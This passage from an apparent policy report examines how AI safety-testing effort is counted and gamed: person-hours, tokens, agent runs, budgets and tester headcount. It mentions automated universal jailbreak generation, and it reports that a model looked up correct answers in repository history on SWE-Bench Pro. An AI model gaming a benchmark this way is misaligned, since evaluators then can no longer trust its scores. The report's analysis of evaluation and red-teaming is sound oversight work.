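Unlike person-hours, dollars can also cover the work of machines. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company improved the safeguards of GPT-5.6 with jailbreaks from intensive automated red teaming. If a program finds in a night what used to take a team a month, person-hours drop even though the search has improved. A company that wanted to keep its hours up would therefore have a reason not to automate.

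One response is to convert machine work into human time, but a simple conversion gives absurd results. Microsoft's test of GPT-5 included almost one million conversations. If a person would need three minutes for each, the test would count as about 50,000 hours, ten times the 5,000 hours that OpenAI reported for its external testers. The total would be the same even if most of the conversations were near-copies.

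METR describes a better way to convert in a review of measures of AI agents' ability. It gives the agent a fixed budget, records its score on a task, and looks up how long people take to reach the same score:

human-equivalent time = s<sub>H</sub><sup>−1</sup>(s<sub>A</sub>(x))

Here s<sub>A</sub>(x) is the agent's score with a budget of x, and s<sub>H</sub><sup>−1</sup> converts a score into the time people need to reach it. METR proposes the measure for agents' abilities in general, but it could also apply to an agent that tests other models. Suppose the task is to find faults in a model that has 20 known ones. People find 4 in 10 hours, 7 in 20 hours and 10 in 40 hours, and then find no more. An agent that finds 7 overnight has done 20 human-equivalent hours of work. Near-copies of the same conversation would not increase this figure, because they find no new faults.

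The measure fails when the model has no faults, which is the case safety testers most hope for. The agent finds nothing, and a person would need no time to match that result, so the agent's night of searching counts as zero hours. Testers could instead calibrate the agent on a different model with known faults and assume that it searches equally well on the new one. That is a strong assumption, particularly if the new model is more capable or hides its faults better.

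Converting an agent's score into person-hours also fails once agents are much better than people. If the agent finds 13 of the 20 faults and people get stuck at 10, no amount of human time corresponds to the agent's score. METR points out that some comparisons with humans become undefined or uninformative when agents do better at every budget, and suggests a cost ratio as one that remains useful. If finding 7 faults costs $2,000 in human wages or $50 in computing, the ratio is 40. This measures the agent's relative cost, but not how much searching anybody did with it. Equal scores can also hide different findings, since the agent's 7 faults may all be simple ones while the people's 7 include the one that matters.

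Human-equivalent time is useful for deciding whether an agent can replace a tester on a known kind of task. It does not belong in the same total as person-hours, because readers couldn't tell how much of the total came from a conversion.

### What regulation has done to auditors' hours

Financial auditors have recorded their hours for decades, and regulators have tried to use the records. Under a reformed South Korean audit law that took effect in November 2018, the accountants' professional body sets standard audit hours for companies according to features such as size and industry. This protects auditors from clients who press for a quick, cheap audit, much as a fixed minimum of testing days would protect testers from pressure to meet a launch date. It also gives audit firms a reason to record the expected number of hours regardless of how many the work required, so a rise in recorded hours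 would not be enough to show that audits had improved.

In November 2024 the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, adopted a rule that would have made many firms publicly disclose figures about their audits, including the share of hours that partners and managers worked. That share would have been more informative than total hours alone. The rule still needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission when the board withdrew it in February 2025, so it is unknown how firms would have responded.

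Surveys going back to the 1970s have found that many auditors work hours they never record. Their managers give them a time budget for each job and judge them partly on whether they keep to it, so a slow auditor may finish the work in the evening without recording the time. The next year's budget then starts from a figure that was too low. Some auditors under pressure also cut the work, for example by marking a step as complete when they have not done it properly.

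AI testing could produce both over-reporting and under-reporting. A developer that has to meet a legal minimum gains from recording too many hours. An outside evaluator's staff, like auditors, may record too few because they work to a fixed fee and a deadline. If a regulator adds the two figures together, the errors may partly cancel out, but the regulator couldn't tell whether they had.

### Padding hours and checking them

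A developer can pad its count of person-hours by paying for more testing. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in its invited test, according to Sharma and colleagues, or about $20 for each of the 4,720 hours, not counting staff and running costs. At that rate, 10,000 more hours would cost about $200,000, which is little compared with the cost of a frontier model. Unskilled testers with no prize to aim for might cost even less.

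Some ways of inflating person-hours cost nothing. A company can count the time its engineers spend using the model for ordinary work, on the grounds that they would have noticed if it misbehaved. It can carry over hours from earlier checkpoints, count a six-person meeting as six hours of testing, or record the same afternoon under both cybersecurity and biological risk. It can also assign people to repeat tests that the model has already passed, which is the hardest practice to object to because careful teams repeat some tests too.

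Detailed time records can expose many of these problems. Entries with a name, a date, an activity and a model fingerprint would reveal double counting and hours spent on the wrong version of the model. They would also show whether a total came from forty people working steadily or four thousand who each took part once. An auditor can compare the entries with the usage logs and question, for example, a tester who claims eight hours of live red teaming but sent only three prompts.

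Time records can't show whether a person was paying attention or knew what to look for. In the test by Sharma and colleagues, the successful strategies among the most serious reports mostly exploited the grading system rather than getting past the filters. Another report looked like a universal jailbreak until the company traced it to a mistake in how it had deployed the filters. Both findings were worth knowing about, but a reader couldn't have learned of either from the total of 4,720 hours or the absence of a universal jailbreak.

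Usage logs record only contact with the model, so checking hours against them misses the time people spend designing tests, reading transcripts or arguing about what a strange answer means. If a regulator accepted only hours that appeared in the logs, testers would have a reason to type more prompts and read fewer transcripts. An auditor could instead pick twenty time entries at random and ask to see the work from each, such as a draft test, notes on a transcript or a list of ideas that failed. A tester who spent the time reading transcripts should be able to describe what was in them.

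## Counting compute, tokens and agent runs

Much of the work in an AI evaluation happens with no person present. A tester might write a task in the afternoon, run several hundred copies of the model on it overnight and read the results the next morning. Person-hours cover only the writing and reading, so developers and evaluators measure the overnight work in agent runs, tokens or dollars. Software logs all three automatically, whereas testers have to remember their hours. But these counts measure the resources that went into the testing, and some of that testing may have had no chance of finding anything.

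### Units with no fixed exchange rate

Tokens are the pieces of text, often short words or parts of longer ones, that a language model reads and writes. Multiplying the number of runs by the tokens per run gives the total tokens, and multiplying that total by the price per token gives the cost, but each step depends on choices that a published total doesn't show.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports its runs, tokens and costs in unusual detail for a public ranking of AI agents. The team tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 agent runs cost about $40,000 and produced logs totalling 2.5 billion tokens, an average of about $1.84 and 115,000 tokens per run. Few runs were close to that average. Running one agent through ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, cost $13 on average, and running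 one through Online Mind2Web, a set of website tasks, cost over $450. The team did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because it expected that to cost about $20,000.

Spending more didn't reliably produce a better result. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, an April 2026 survey of evaluation costs, cites two of the leaderboard's entries for Online Mind2Web. One cost $1,577 and solved 40 percent of the tasks, while the other cost $171 and solved 42 percent. An independent reproduction of the leaderboard, also mentioned in the survey, took 242 "agent runs" and cost $46,000. At about $190 each, these must be passes through whole benchmarks. Counted as single attempts at a task, the same work would be many thousands of runs.

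Effort measured in dollars depends on model prices. When Kapoor and colleagues did their tests, a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and OpenAI had cut the price of o3 by 80 percent since its release. After such a cut, the same evaluation counts as a fifth of the effort. Developers also don't pay the list prices that outside evaluators usually pay to test the same models.

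Tokens seem more stable, but evaluators count them differently. An agent's model rereads the history of the run at every step. If an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the run contains 200,000 tokens of text, but the model has read about 10 million. Providers cache the repeated part and charge less for it. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) includes cached input in its totals and notes that the choice of counting method moves a curve of score against tokens sideways without changing its shape. A developer that started counting cached input could report many times more tokens for the same work.

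The price per token can vary widely between projects. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so a run that used its whole allowance cost at most $1.20 per million tokens. The leaderboard's average was about $16 per million. At $1.20 per million, the leaderboard's $40,000 would have bought about 33 billion tokens. The two projects used different models and tasks, and may have counted cached text differently.

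### What larger budgets uncovered

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model's score depends on its token budget. The study, led by AISI, covers seven benchmarks and up to 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. The team tested six models on all five general benchmarks. For cybersecurity, it reused AISI's earlier results from ten models on 71 short hacking exercises and from five models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

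Each model made five runs at each task, or five under each of two conditions on the general benchmarks. In one condition the model was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other only that its answer had been received. All the models used the same simple scaffold, which summarized earlier work when the model's memory filled up and allowed up to 999 answers per run. A run counted as a success if any answer was correct. If a model kept giving the same answer, a second AI model detected this and ended the run.

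The researchers then compared the scores at their own large budgets with the scores at the budgets that evaluators typically use. Where typical budgets span a range, the table gives the top of it:

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens per run) | Budget in the study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
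| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

FrontierMath scores rose about 12 points with a tenfold increase in budget, while HealthBench scores barely rose with a budget 625 times as large. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on 12 tasks and the gain varied widely between models. The starting points for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench are also approximate, because the published limits cover only a model's output, while the study also counted its input.

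Evaluators already use large budgets for software tests, so the small gains there don't show that compute is unimportant. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports a gain of about 25 percent on the two software benchmarks by 10 million. A developer could make extra compute look worthless or valuable by choosing where the comparison starts.

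The gain from the larger budget also depended on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they weren't. Hackers usually get this kind of feedback, because an attack either works or fails. Someone following a model's instructions for a chemical synthesis may not find out for weeks whether it worked. So which condition is more realistic depends on the threat model.

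The token budget had a large effect on measured ability in cybersecurity. AISI estimates the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. For the best current models, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend among models released over the past year was also about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. A government that relied on tests with the smaller budget would have underestimated both the models' ability and how fast it was growing.

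No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it, up from the 14 hours given in its earlier paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. In that paper, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent and required no special skill from the person running the agent. In AISI's first tests with large budgets, models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only after 10 million to 50 million tokens. If AISI had stopped at 10 million, it would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

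Readers often can't tell whether a published score has this problem. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 system cards, papers, leaderboards and announcements for the same benchmarks. Of these, 42 gave no token limit and 34 omitted the number of runs per task.

### The slope at the end of the curve

These results are easier to read as a capability curve, with the token budget along the bottom and the score up the side. If the curve is still rising where the test stopped, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues measure how steeply it is rising with

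slope at the cap = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log<sub>10</sub>(2)

Here y is the score in percent, and the cap is the largest budget in the test. The numerator is the gain from the last doubling. Dividing it by log<sub>10</sub>(2), about 0.301, converts it into points per tenfold increase in budget. If a model scores 48 percent at 5 million tokens and 52 percent at 10 million, the slope is 4 / 0.301, or about 13 points per tenfold increase. If the trend continued, the model would score about 65 percent at 100 million tokens, but the trend may not continue.

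McFadyen and colleagues call remaining growth weak when the slope is below 1. By this standard, all ten models were still improving on the short hacking exercises at 50 million tokens, and all six models on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million. All six had levelled off on HealthBench within the typical budget.

The threshold for counting a curve as flat is too low for a small benchmark. Under one feedback condition, a model makes only 60 runs on the 12 FrontierMath tasks. If a single run succeeds late, between 5 and 10 million tokens, the score rises by 1.7 points, which gives a slope of 5.5 points per tenfold increase in tokens. One lucky run can therefore determine whether the curve counts as flat. A developer that reports a slope should also report how many late successes produced it.

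A curve can also flatten because of the set-up, for instance if the scaffold handles long runs badly, or because runs end early. On FrontierMath without feedback, 94 percent of runs ended because the model was repeating itself, and only 6 percent used up their 10 million tokens. A developer that advertised "10 million tokens per run" based on such a test would be describing an allowance that most runs did not use up. To detect this, an auditor needs the median number of tokens used per run and the share of failed runs that reached the limit.

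The curve can also depend on how evaluators obtain its points. McFadyen and colleagues read the score at 5 million tokens from runs that were free to continue to 10 million. METR points out that this matches separate runs at each budget only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the budget it expects. An agent that knows it has a week may spend the first day planning, and so score lower after that day than one that knew it had only a day.

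### Spending where nothing is left to find

A developer could easily inflate its token total using HealthBench. Five runs on each of 100 tasks use at most 8 million tokens at the typical limit of 16,000 per run. Raising the limit to 10 million per run raises the maximum to 5 billion. If the developer also switched off the check for repeated answers, the runs could use much of that maximum, and it could publish a total hundreds of times larger after learning almost nothing new.

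It could also turn up the model's reasoning effort, a setting on many models that controls how much they work through a problem before and between actions. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared effort settings on the same tasks. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6-sol on SWE-Bench Pro, the average cost of these tasks rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Kapoor and colleagues had found that higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark.

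Even when a score rises with effort, the increase may not reflect greater ability. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, an agent could find the correct repair in the history of the software it was fixing. GPT-5.6-sol looked at this answer on 16 percent of tasks at low effort and 75 percent at its second-highest setting, so some of the extra tokens went to finding answers. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at the higher setting dropped from 77 to 59 percent.

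Repeating tasks can also use compute without adding much information. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes an AISI tool called optstop, which stops repeating a task once further repeats would barely change the estimated score. It tracks a credible interval, the range that probably contains the true score, and stops when the interval is narrow enough or no longer shrinking. Pilditch tried it on nine evaluations of about 200 tasks with ten repeats each. The tool would have cut between 57 and 97 percent of the planned runs and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

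Those runs added little to an average score, but they weren't all padding, because testers don't always want an average. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 500 attempts, that success is the important result, even though it barely changes the average. Optstop therefore requires a much narrower interval when the estimated success rate is below 1 percent. None of the nine evaluations had a rate that low, so they don't show how many runs the tool would save in a search for rare dangers. Pilditch tested the narrower interval separately.

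Optstop also records why it stopped each part of a test, which AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents as a way to check the claimed savings. Evaluators can apply it to a finished test, so an auditor could run it on a developer's logs to see how many runs came after the estimate had settled. The developer would then have to explain those later runs.

Some runs contain no testing. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave models 39 hacking challenges, three times each. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts before using a single tool, at a total cost of $1.64. The researchers attribute its score of zero to a policy filter and do not treat it as evidence that the model lacks the ability. A developer that reported only the number of runs could truthfully claim 117 hacking tests with no successful attack. Reporting the share of refused runs, or the cost of just over a cent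 per run, would reveal the lack of testing.

### One deep run or ten shallow ones

A developer with a fixed number of tokens can still raise its count of runs by making each one shorter. Whether this harms the test depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run that had the whole budget with ten runs that each had a tenth of it, and counted the ten as a success if any of them solved the task:

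| Benchmark | Total tokens | One deep run | Ten shallow runs | Total at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

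At the largest budgets, splitting the budget across separate runs helped on every benchmark. It helped most on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where the model answers from knowledge and reasoning, so starting over loses little progress and may avoid an early mistake. (HealthBench has no right or wrong answers, so the researchers counted scores above the median as successes.) On the other three benchmarks, the agent has to build something over many steps, and ten runs did better than one only near the top of the budget range.

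Splitting a token budget into runs smaller than the figures in the last column lowered performance. For example, a developer with 12 million tokens for the 12 FrontierMath tasks could make 12 runs of 1 million tokens or 120 runs of 100,000. The second plan produces ten times as many runs, but the study suggests it would solve fewer tasks. In a test for dangerous abilities, that plan would make the model look less capable while letting the developer report more effort for the same money.

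Splitting also helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse with ten runs than with one, even at the full 10 million tokens. If this continues, testers who use short runs will miss more of what future models can do. The problem is already extreme on The Last Ones, where no model has finished the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester with 3 billion tokens could make 100 runs of 30 million or 3,000 runs of 1 million, but the 3,000 shorter runs would almost certainly all fail to complete the attack.

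A count of runs also favours short tasks. AISI found that when the time a person would need for a task doubles, the tokens an agent needs rise by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2. A 40-hour task therefore takes about 13 to 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. A team that wants many runs from a limited budget will be tempted to drop the long tasks first, which are the most likely to reveal something new.

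### What a clean record rules out

Counting runs makes the most sense when testers are looking for something rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n runs is

P(detect) = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If a behaviour occurs once in 1,000 runs, a test with 100 runs has about a 10 percent chance of catching it. With 1,000 runs the chance is 63 percent, and with 3,000 it is 95 percent.

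Testers usually have the opposite problem, because they know n and want to learn about p. If n runs show nothing, the highest rate that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence is the p for which (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05. For large n that is very nearly

p = 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The same calculation, with hours in place of runs, gave the limit of about 1,600 hours for Anthropic's invited jailbreak test. After 10,000 clean runs, the true rate is probably below 0.03 percent. If users give the model a million similar tasks a day, that rate allows up to 300 incidents a day.

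The rule assumes that somebody would recognize the behaviour. When Kapoor and colleagues had a language model read their logs, it found agents that had booked flights with the wrong credit card. These runs scored zero, the same as runs in which the agent declined to answer, so nobody could have found the problem from the scores. If a check catches only half of the bad runs, there can be twice as many before one is likely to be detected, and the limit becomes 6/n.

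The rule also applies only to runs like those in the test. Ten thousand runs of 100,000 tokens without misbehaviour put an upper bound on how often the model misbehaves within 100,000 tokens, but they give no bound for a behaviour that needs 30 million tokens to develop, because it cannot appear in runs that short, however many there are.

### Ten thousand runs worth two hundred

Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. Testers rarely write 10,000 different scenarios. They might write 100 and run each one 100 times, and the repeats resemble one another. Survey statisticians have the same difficulty when they interview several people from one household, and they correct for it with an effective sample size:

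n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs and m is the number of repeats per scenario. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between scenarios. When ρ = 0, a repeat is as informative as a new scenario, and when ρ = 1, every repeat gives the same result as the first. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses this correlation to separate task difficulty from agent inconsistency.

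With 100 repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 10,000 runs are equivalent to about 198 independent runs. Running each scenario 10,000 times instead, for a total of a million runs, would raise that number to just under 200. Spreading the original 10,000 runs over 1,000 scenarios would raise it to about 1,800.

Suppose a model misbehaves only in certain scenarios, and in half of its runs of each. Repeating one of those scenarios 100 times will almost certainly reveal the problem. But if testers run 100 scenarios this way and see no misbehaviour, up to 3 percent of all such scenarios could still be triggers, by the rule of three. The model's overall rate of misbehaviour could then be half that, or 1.5 percent. This is about the limit that 198 independent runs would give, and fifty times the 0.03 percent that a reader would calculate by treating all 10,000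 runs as independent. Misbehaviour that clusters differently can give a lower limit for the same correlation between runs, so the effective number of runs is a rough guide when tests find no misbehaviour.

A developer could exploit the choice of ρ, the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If no run shows the behaviour, the results don't vary, so nobody can estimate ρ from them. The developer then has to borrow a value from another behaviour or an older model, and would prefer a low one because it makes the runs count as more independent evidence. The cautious alternative is to assume ρ is 1 and count scenarios instead of runs. Even that overstates the evidence if the scenarios differ only in names and numbers.

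Repeated runs are still useful for comparing agents, since luck may strongly affect the result of a single run. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) separates real differences between agent set-ups from run-to-run noise, and calculates how many runs a reliable comparison needs for each task. The April survey estimates that running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

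### Test miles for self-driving cars

Makers of self-driving cars have long reported their testing in miles, a measure with similar problems to counting agent runs. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it killed people no more often than human drivers do. The American rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three the fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars more than 12 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, and the earlier miles might no longer count after a major software update.

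Simulation produces miles much faster. Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, logged about 2.5 billion simulated miles in 2016, nine times the RAND figure. But these miles couldn't establish the cars' fatality rate. Engineers used the simulator to replay variations of difficult encounters, which helps find faults but makes the miles highly correlated. A simulator also leaves out hazards that its programmers didn't think of.

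California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their test miles on its public roads and how often a human driver had to take over. For 2019, Baidu reported about 18,000 miles per takeover, based on 108,000 miles and six takeovers. Waymo reported about 13,000 miles per takeover over 1.45 million miles. Companies also chose their own routes and had some discretion over which takeovers to count. Waymo and its rival Cruise publicly criticized the measure.

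Miles driven became a more informative measure when companies could compare them with outcomes. In 2025 Waymo researchers compared crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with those of people driving in the same cities, and found far fewer crashes with injuries. That distance is still too short to support strong conclusions about deaths. Evaluators of AI agents can use a count of runs to estimate an upper limit on how often a model misbehaves, but they usually have no accepted rate to compare it with. For most dangers they lack even a human baseline, because nobody knows how often a human employee in the same position would sabotage a project or copy confidential files.

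### Minimum informative budgets

AISI plans to define "minimum informative budgets" for its tests. A budget would be large enough once extra compute no longer helped a model solve harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach if at least two runs solve it. The minimum would be around 16,000 tokens per run for HealthBench and above 50 million for AISI's short hacking exercises, where every model was still improving at 50 million.

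This has many advantages over raw totals. A developer would get no credit for tokens beyond the minimum, so it would gain nothing by spending 5 billion tokens on HealthBench. Runs shorter than the minimum wouldn't count either, so splitting the budget into short runs wouldn't help. The cost also looks manageable. At AISI's average of $10 per run, five runs on each of 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Ten times that would still be less than the $95,000 Anthropic paid out in its invited jailbreak test.

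One weakness is that a curve can be flat before it starts to rise. Suppose a model completes The Last Ones in none of its runs at 5, 10 or 20 million tokens. The slope is zero, so the budget looks sufficient, but the first success might come at 30 million. Partial scores help, and AISI counts how many of the 32 steps an agent completes. Testers could also estimate the budget from how long the task would take a person. If one-hour tasks of the same kind take 2 million tokens, then under AISI's relationship a 20-hour task would need about 16 to 40 million, and a test that stopped at 10 million would be too short even if its curve were flat.

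Some curves may never level off at an affordable budget. In AISI's first tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate. An evaluator who has to stop while the score is still rising should report it as a lower bound, along with the slope. AISI's partner in those tests, the security company Irregular, suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This typically falls as the budget grows, then rises once most of the extra tokens go to hopeless runs. The budget where it is lowest is sensible for a tester who wants to avoid waste, but an attacker who needs only one success may be willing to spend much more.

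Evaluators who can't afford the minimum may leave out the most expensive tasks. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulated evaluators who drop the hardest tasks first when money is short. Those who judged models by a weighted benchmark score noticed late, and sometimes never, that a model had crossed a danger threshold. The delay disappeared when they instead fitted a curve of success against task difficulty. This suggests that a shortage of money does less harm if evaluators record how hard each task is. However, the simulation assumes that success declines regularly with difficulty, which may not hold for a model that is unusually good at one dangerous thing.

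Developers that choose their own set-up could also game a minimum budget by using a poor scaffold, which can make the curve level off early and produce a lower minimum. McFadyen and colleagues used a single simple scaffold and describe their results as a conservative lower bound, because better elicitation might extend the gains. Regulators would also need to update the minimum over time. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets than older ones did, so a minimum based on last year's models could be too small for this year's.

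The budget sets only the length of each run. Testers looking for rare misbehaviour still need enough different scenarios, and they can use the rule of three to estimate how many. An auditor could also use the rule to check the budget, by picking 60 failed runs at random and letting them continue to twice the original limit. If none of them then succeeds, probably no more than 5 percent of all the failed runs would have succeeded with the longer limit.

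## Counting testers and grading their expertise

An automated test can produce thousands of answers about growing a virus, but somebody has to judge which of them would work in a laboratory. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) points out that this judgment requires more knowledge as models become more capable. Developers therefore publicize who their testers were. But the reported figures of 400 external testers for GPT-5 and 16 biosafety experts for ChatGPT agent don't show how likely those testers were to find a fault.

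### How developers choose testers

According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI's own staff usually make the initial choice of risks to test, based on early results, known problem areas and the model's expected uses, and then look for testers with relevant expertise. The priorities for GPT-4 included natural science, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously, while misleading pictures and bias mattered more for the image generator DALL-E 3. The testers may be individuals, academic groups or specialist firms, and once they start work they can suggest risks that the staff overlooked.

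OpenAI also decides which version of the model the testers get. A version without safeguards can reveal abilities that the released model's refusals would hide, but if it is too early, it may seem less capable than the finished model. A nearly finished version shows how well the safeguards hold up. Only the released product has the full set of safeguards, including account monitoring, and by then the public is using it too.

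Ahmad and colleagues list some facts that a developer might disclose after testing: which versions were tested and when, the kinds of risk, the testers' backgrounds, and examples that influenced decisions. The list doesn't include who paid the testers or how good they were at finding faults.

Five facts about testers are easy to confuse. Headcount is the number of people. Credentials are their degrees, jobs and publications. Demonstrated skill is their record of finding faults when someone else already knew the answers. Independence means they can choose what to examine and report bad news without losing pay or future work. Access is the model versions, tools and information they get. A developer could hire 16 virologists and let them chat with a version that refuses most questions about biology. The headcount and credentials would look good in a system card, but the virologists would learn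 little about the model's capabilities in biology.

### How many people it takes

Software designers worked on the question of headcount long before AI developers did. They wanted to know how many people should try out a program to find most of the places where users get stuck. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted one formula to the results of 11 studies:

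Found(i) = N(1 − (1 − λ)<sup>i</sup>)

Here N is the total number of problems, i is the number of testers, and λ is the chance that one tester finds the average problem. The formula has the same form as the one for detecting rare misbehaviour in repeated runs, with testers in place of runs.

The average λ in the studies was 0.31. At that value, five testers find 84 percent of the problems. If λ is 0.05, five testers find only 23 percent, and finding 84 percent takes about 36 testers. The fact that five people tested a model is therefore not very informative without some idea of λ, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.58 even in these studies of ordinary software.

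Expertise accounts for some of the variation. Three groups separately examined a telephone banking system with 16 known problems, and Nielsen and Landauer fitted a curve to each group's results. The last column follows from the formula:

| Group | λ | Total number of problems, according to the curve | Problems five people would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-specialists | 0.21 | 12 | 8.3 |
| Usability specialists | 0.38 | 16 | 14.5 |
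| Specialists in both usability and this kind of system | 0.58 | 16 | 15.8 |

By these curves, a single person with both specialities would find about nine problems, slightly more than five non-specialists would find together. The non-specialists' curve levels off at 12 problems, so even 15 of them would find fewer than five usability specialists would. Some problems may have been nearly impossible to notice without the training. The same could easily happen in AI testing, where a hundred amateurs might all fail to notice that a model had solved the hardest step of a chemical synthesis.

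An average λ can also conceal that testers are missing the faults that matter most. Suppose half the faults are easy and half are hard, and each tester has a 57 percent chance of noticing each easy fault and a 5 percent chance of noticing each hard one. The average is 31 percent, but five testers would find about 61 percent of the faults, rather than the 84 percent expected if each tester had a 31 percent chance of noticing each fault. Most of the faults they missed would be hard ones. In usability testing, severe problems tend to be easier to find than minor ones because they stop people from finishing the task. But there is no reason to expect dangerous abilities in an AI model to be easier to find, since they may show up only when an expert asks the right question.

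### The dispute over five users

The result for five testers became a popular rule after Nielsen (2000) promoted it in a column on web design. He estimated that finding every problem would take about 15 testers, but he preferred three rounds of five, so that designers could fix the first problems before looking for more.

Jared Spool and Will Schroeder replied in 2001 that five users were nowhere near enough for testing websites. Part of the disagreement is about what the 84 or 85 percent refers to. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* explains that five users find about 85 percent of the problems that affect at least 31 percent of users, and only on the tasks they tried. The result also depends on which five users are chosen. In a 2003 experiment with 60 users, some random groups of five found 99 percent of the known problems and others only 55 percent.

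The rule suits its original purpose, since a designer who misses a confusing button can fix it next month. It is a poor guide for AI safety testing, where a fault that affects one user in a million can matter. Nielsen's advice on mixed audiences is more relevant. He recommends testing three or four users from each group when a product has two distinct groups, and three from each when it has more. These numbers are smaller because different groups run into many of the same problems. Virologists and hackers who test an AI model probably find far fewer problems in common, so each field needs nearly a full team.

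### What each additional person contributes

The formula predicts that each new tester will find fewer new problems than the last. But *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) found that the number of reported flaws grew slightly faster than the number of researchers in 35 bug-bounty programs, in which companies pay outside researchers for reporting security flaws. Flaws grew as the number of researchers to the power of 1.10, so a program with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many reported flaws.

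An individual researcher's chance of finding another flaw in the same program, however, fell quickly with each success, and many researchers moved on to newer programs. Maillart and colleagues conclude that each person's particular skills uncover a limited number of flaws, and that newcomers find flaws others can't. They advise companies to focus on recruiting new people instead of keeping those who have already done well.

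This is the best argument for a high headcount, but it doesn't show that doubling the testers of an AI model would double the findings. Maillart and colleagues compared different programs, and a huge website probably attracts more researchers than a small one and also has more flaws. Their data came from records of rewards, so people who searched and found nothing probably don't appear in it. A developer who counts everyone with a log-in uses a much looser definition of a researcher.

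### Estimating what two teams missed

If two teams look for faults separately, their results can be used to estimate how many faults both teams missed. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, release them and see how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose one team finds 20 faults in a model and another finds 15, and 10 faults are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults. If it also found half of all the faults, its 15 must be half of the total:

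N = (n<sub>1</sub> × n<sub>2</sub>) / m = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Here n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of faults each team found, and m is the number both found. Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 faults, so about five of the estimated 30 remain undiscovered. Nielsen and Landauer's formula, solved for two testers, gives nearly the same total, 30.6.

With numbers this small, the estimate has a margin of error of about seven faults in either direction. Nielsen and Landauer found that their estimates of N had a standard deviation of 21 percent with four testers and 11 percent with five. They consider the estimates reasonably tight with about six or more testers.

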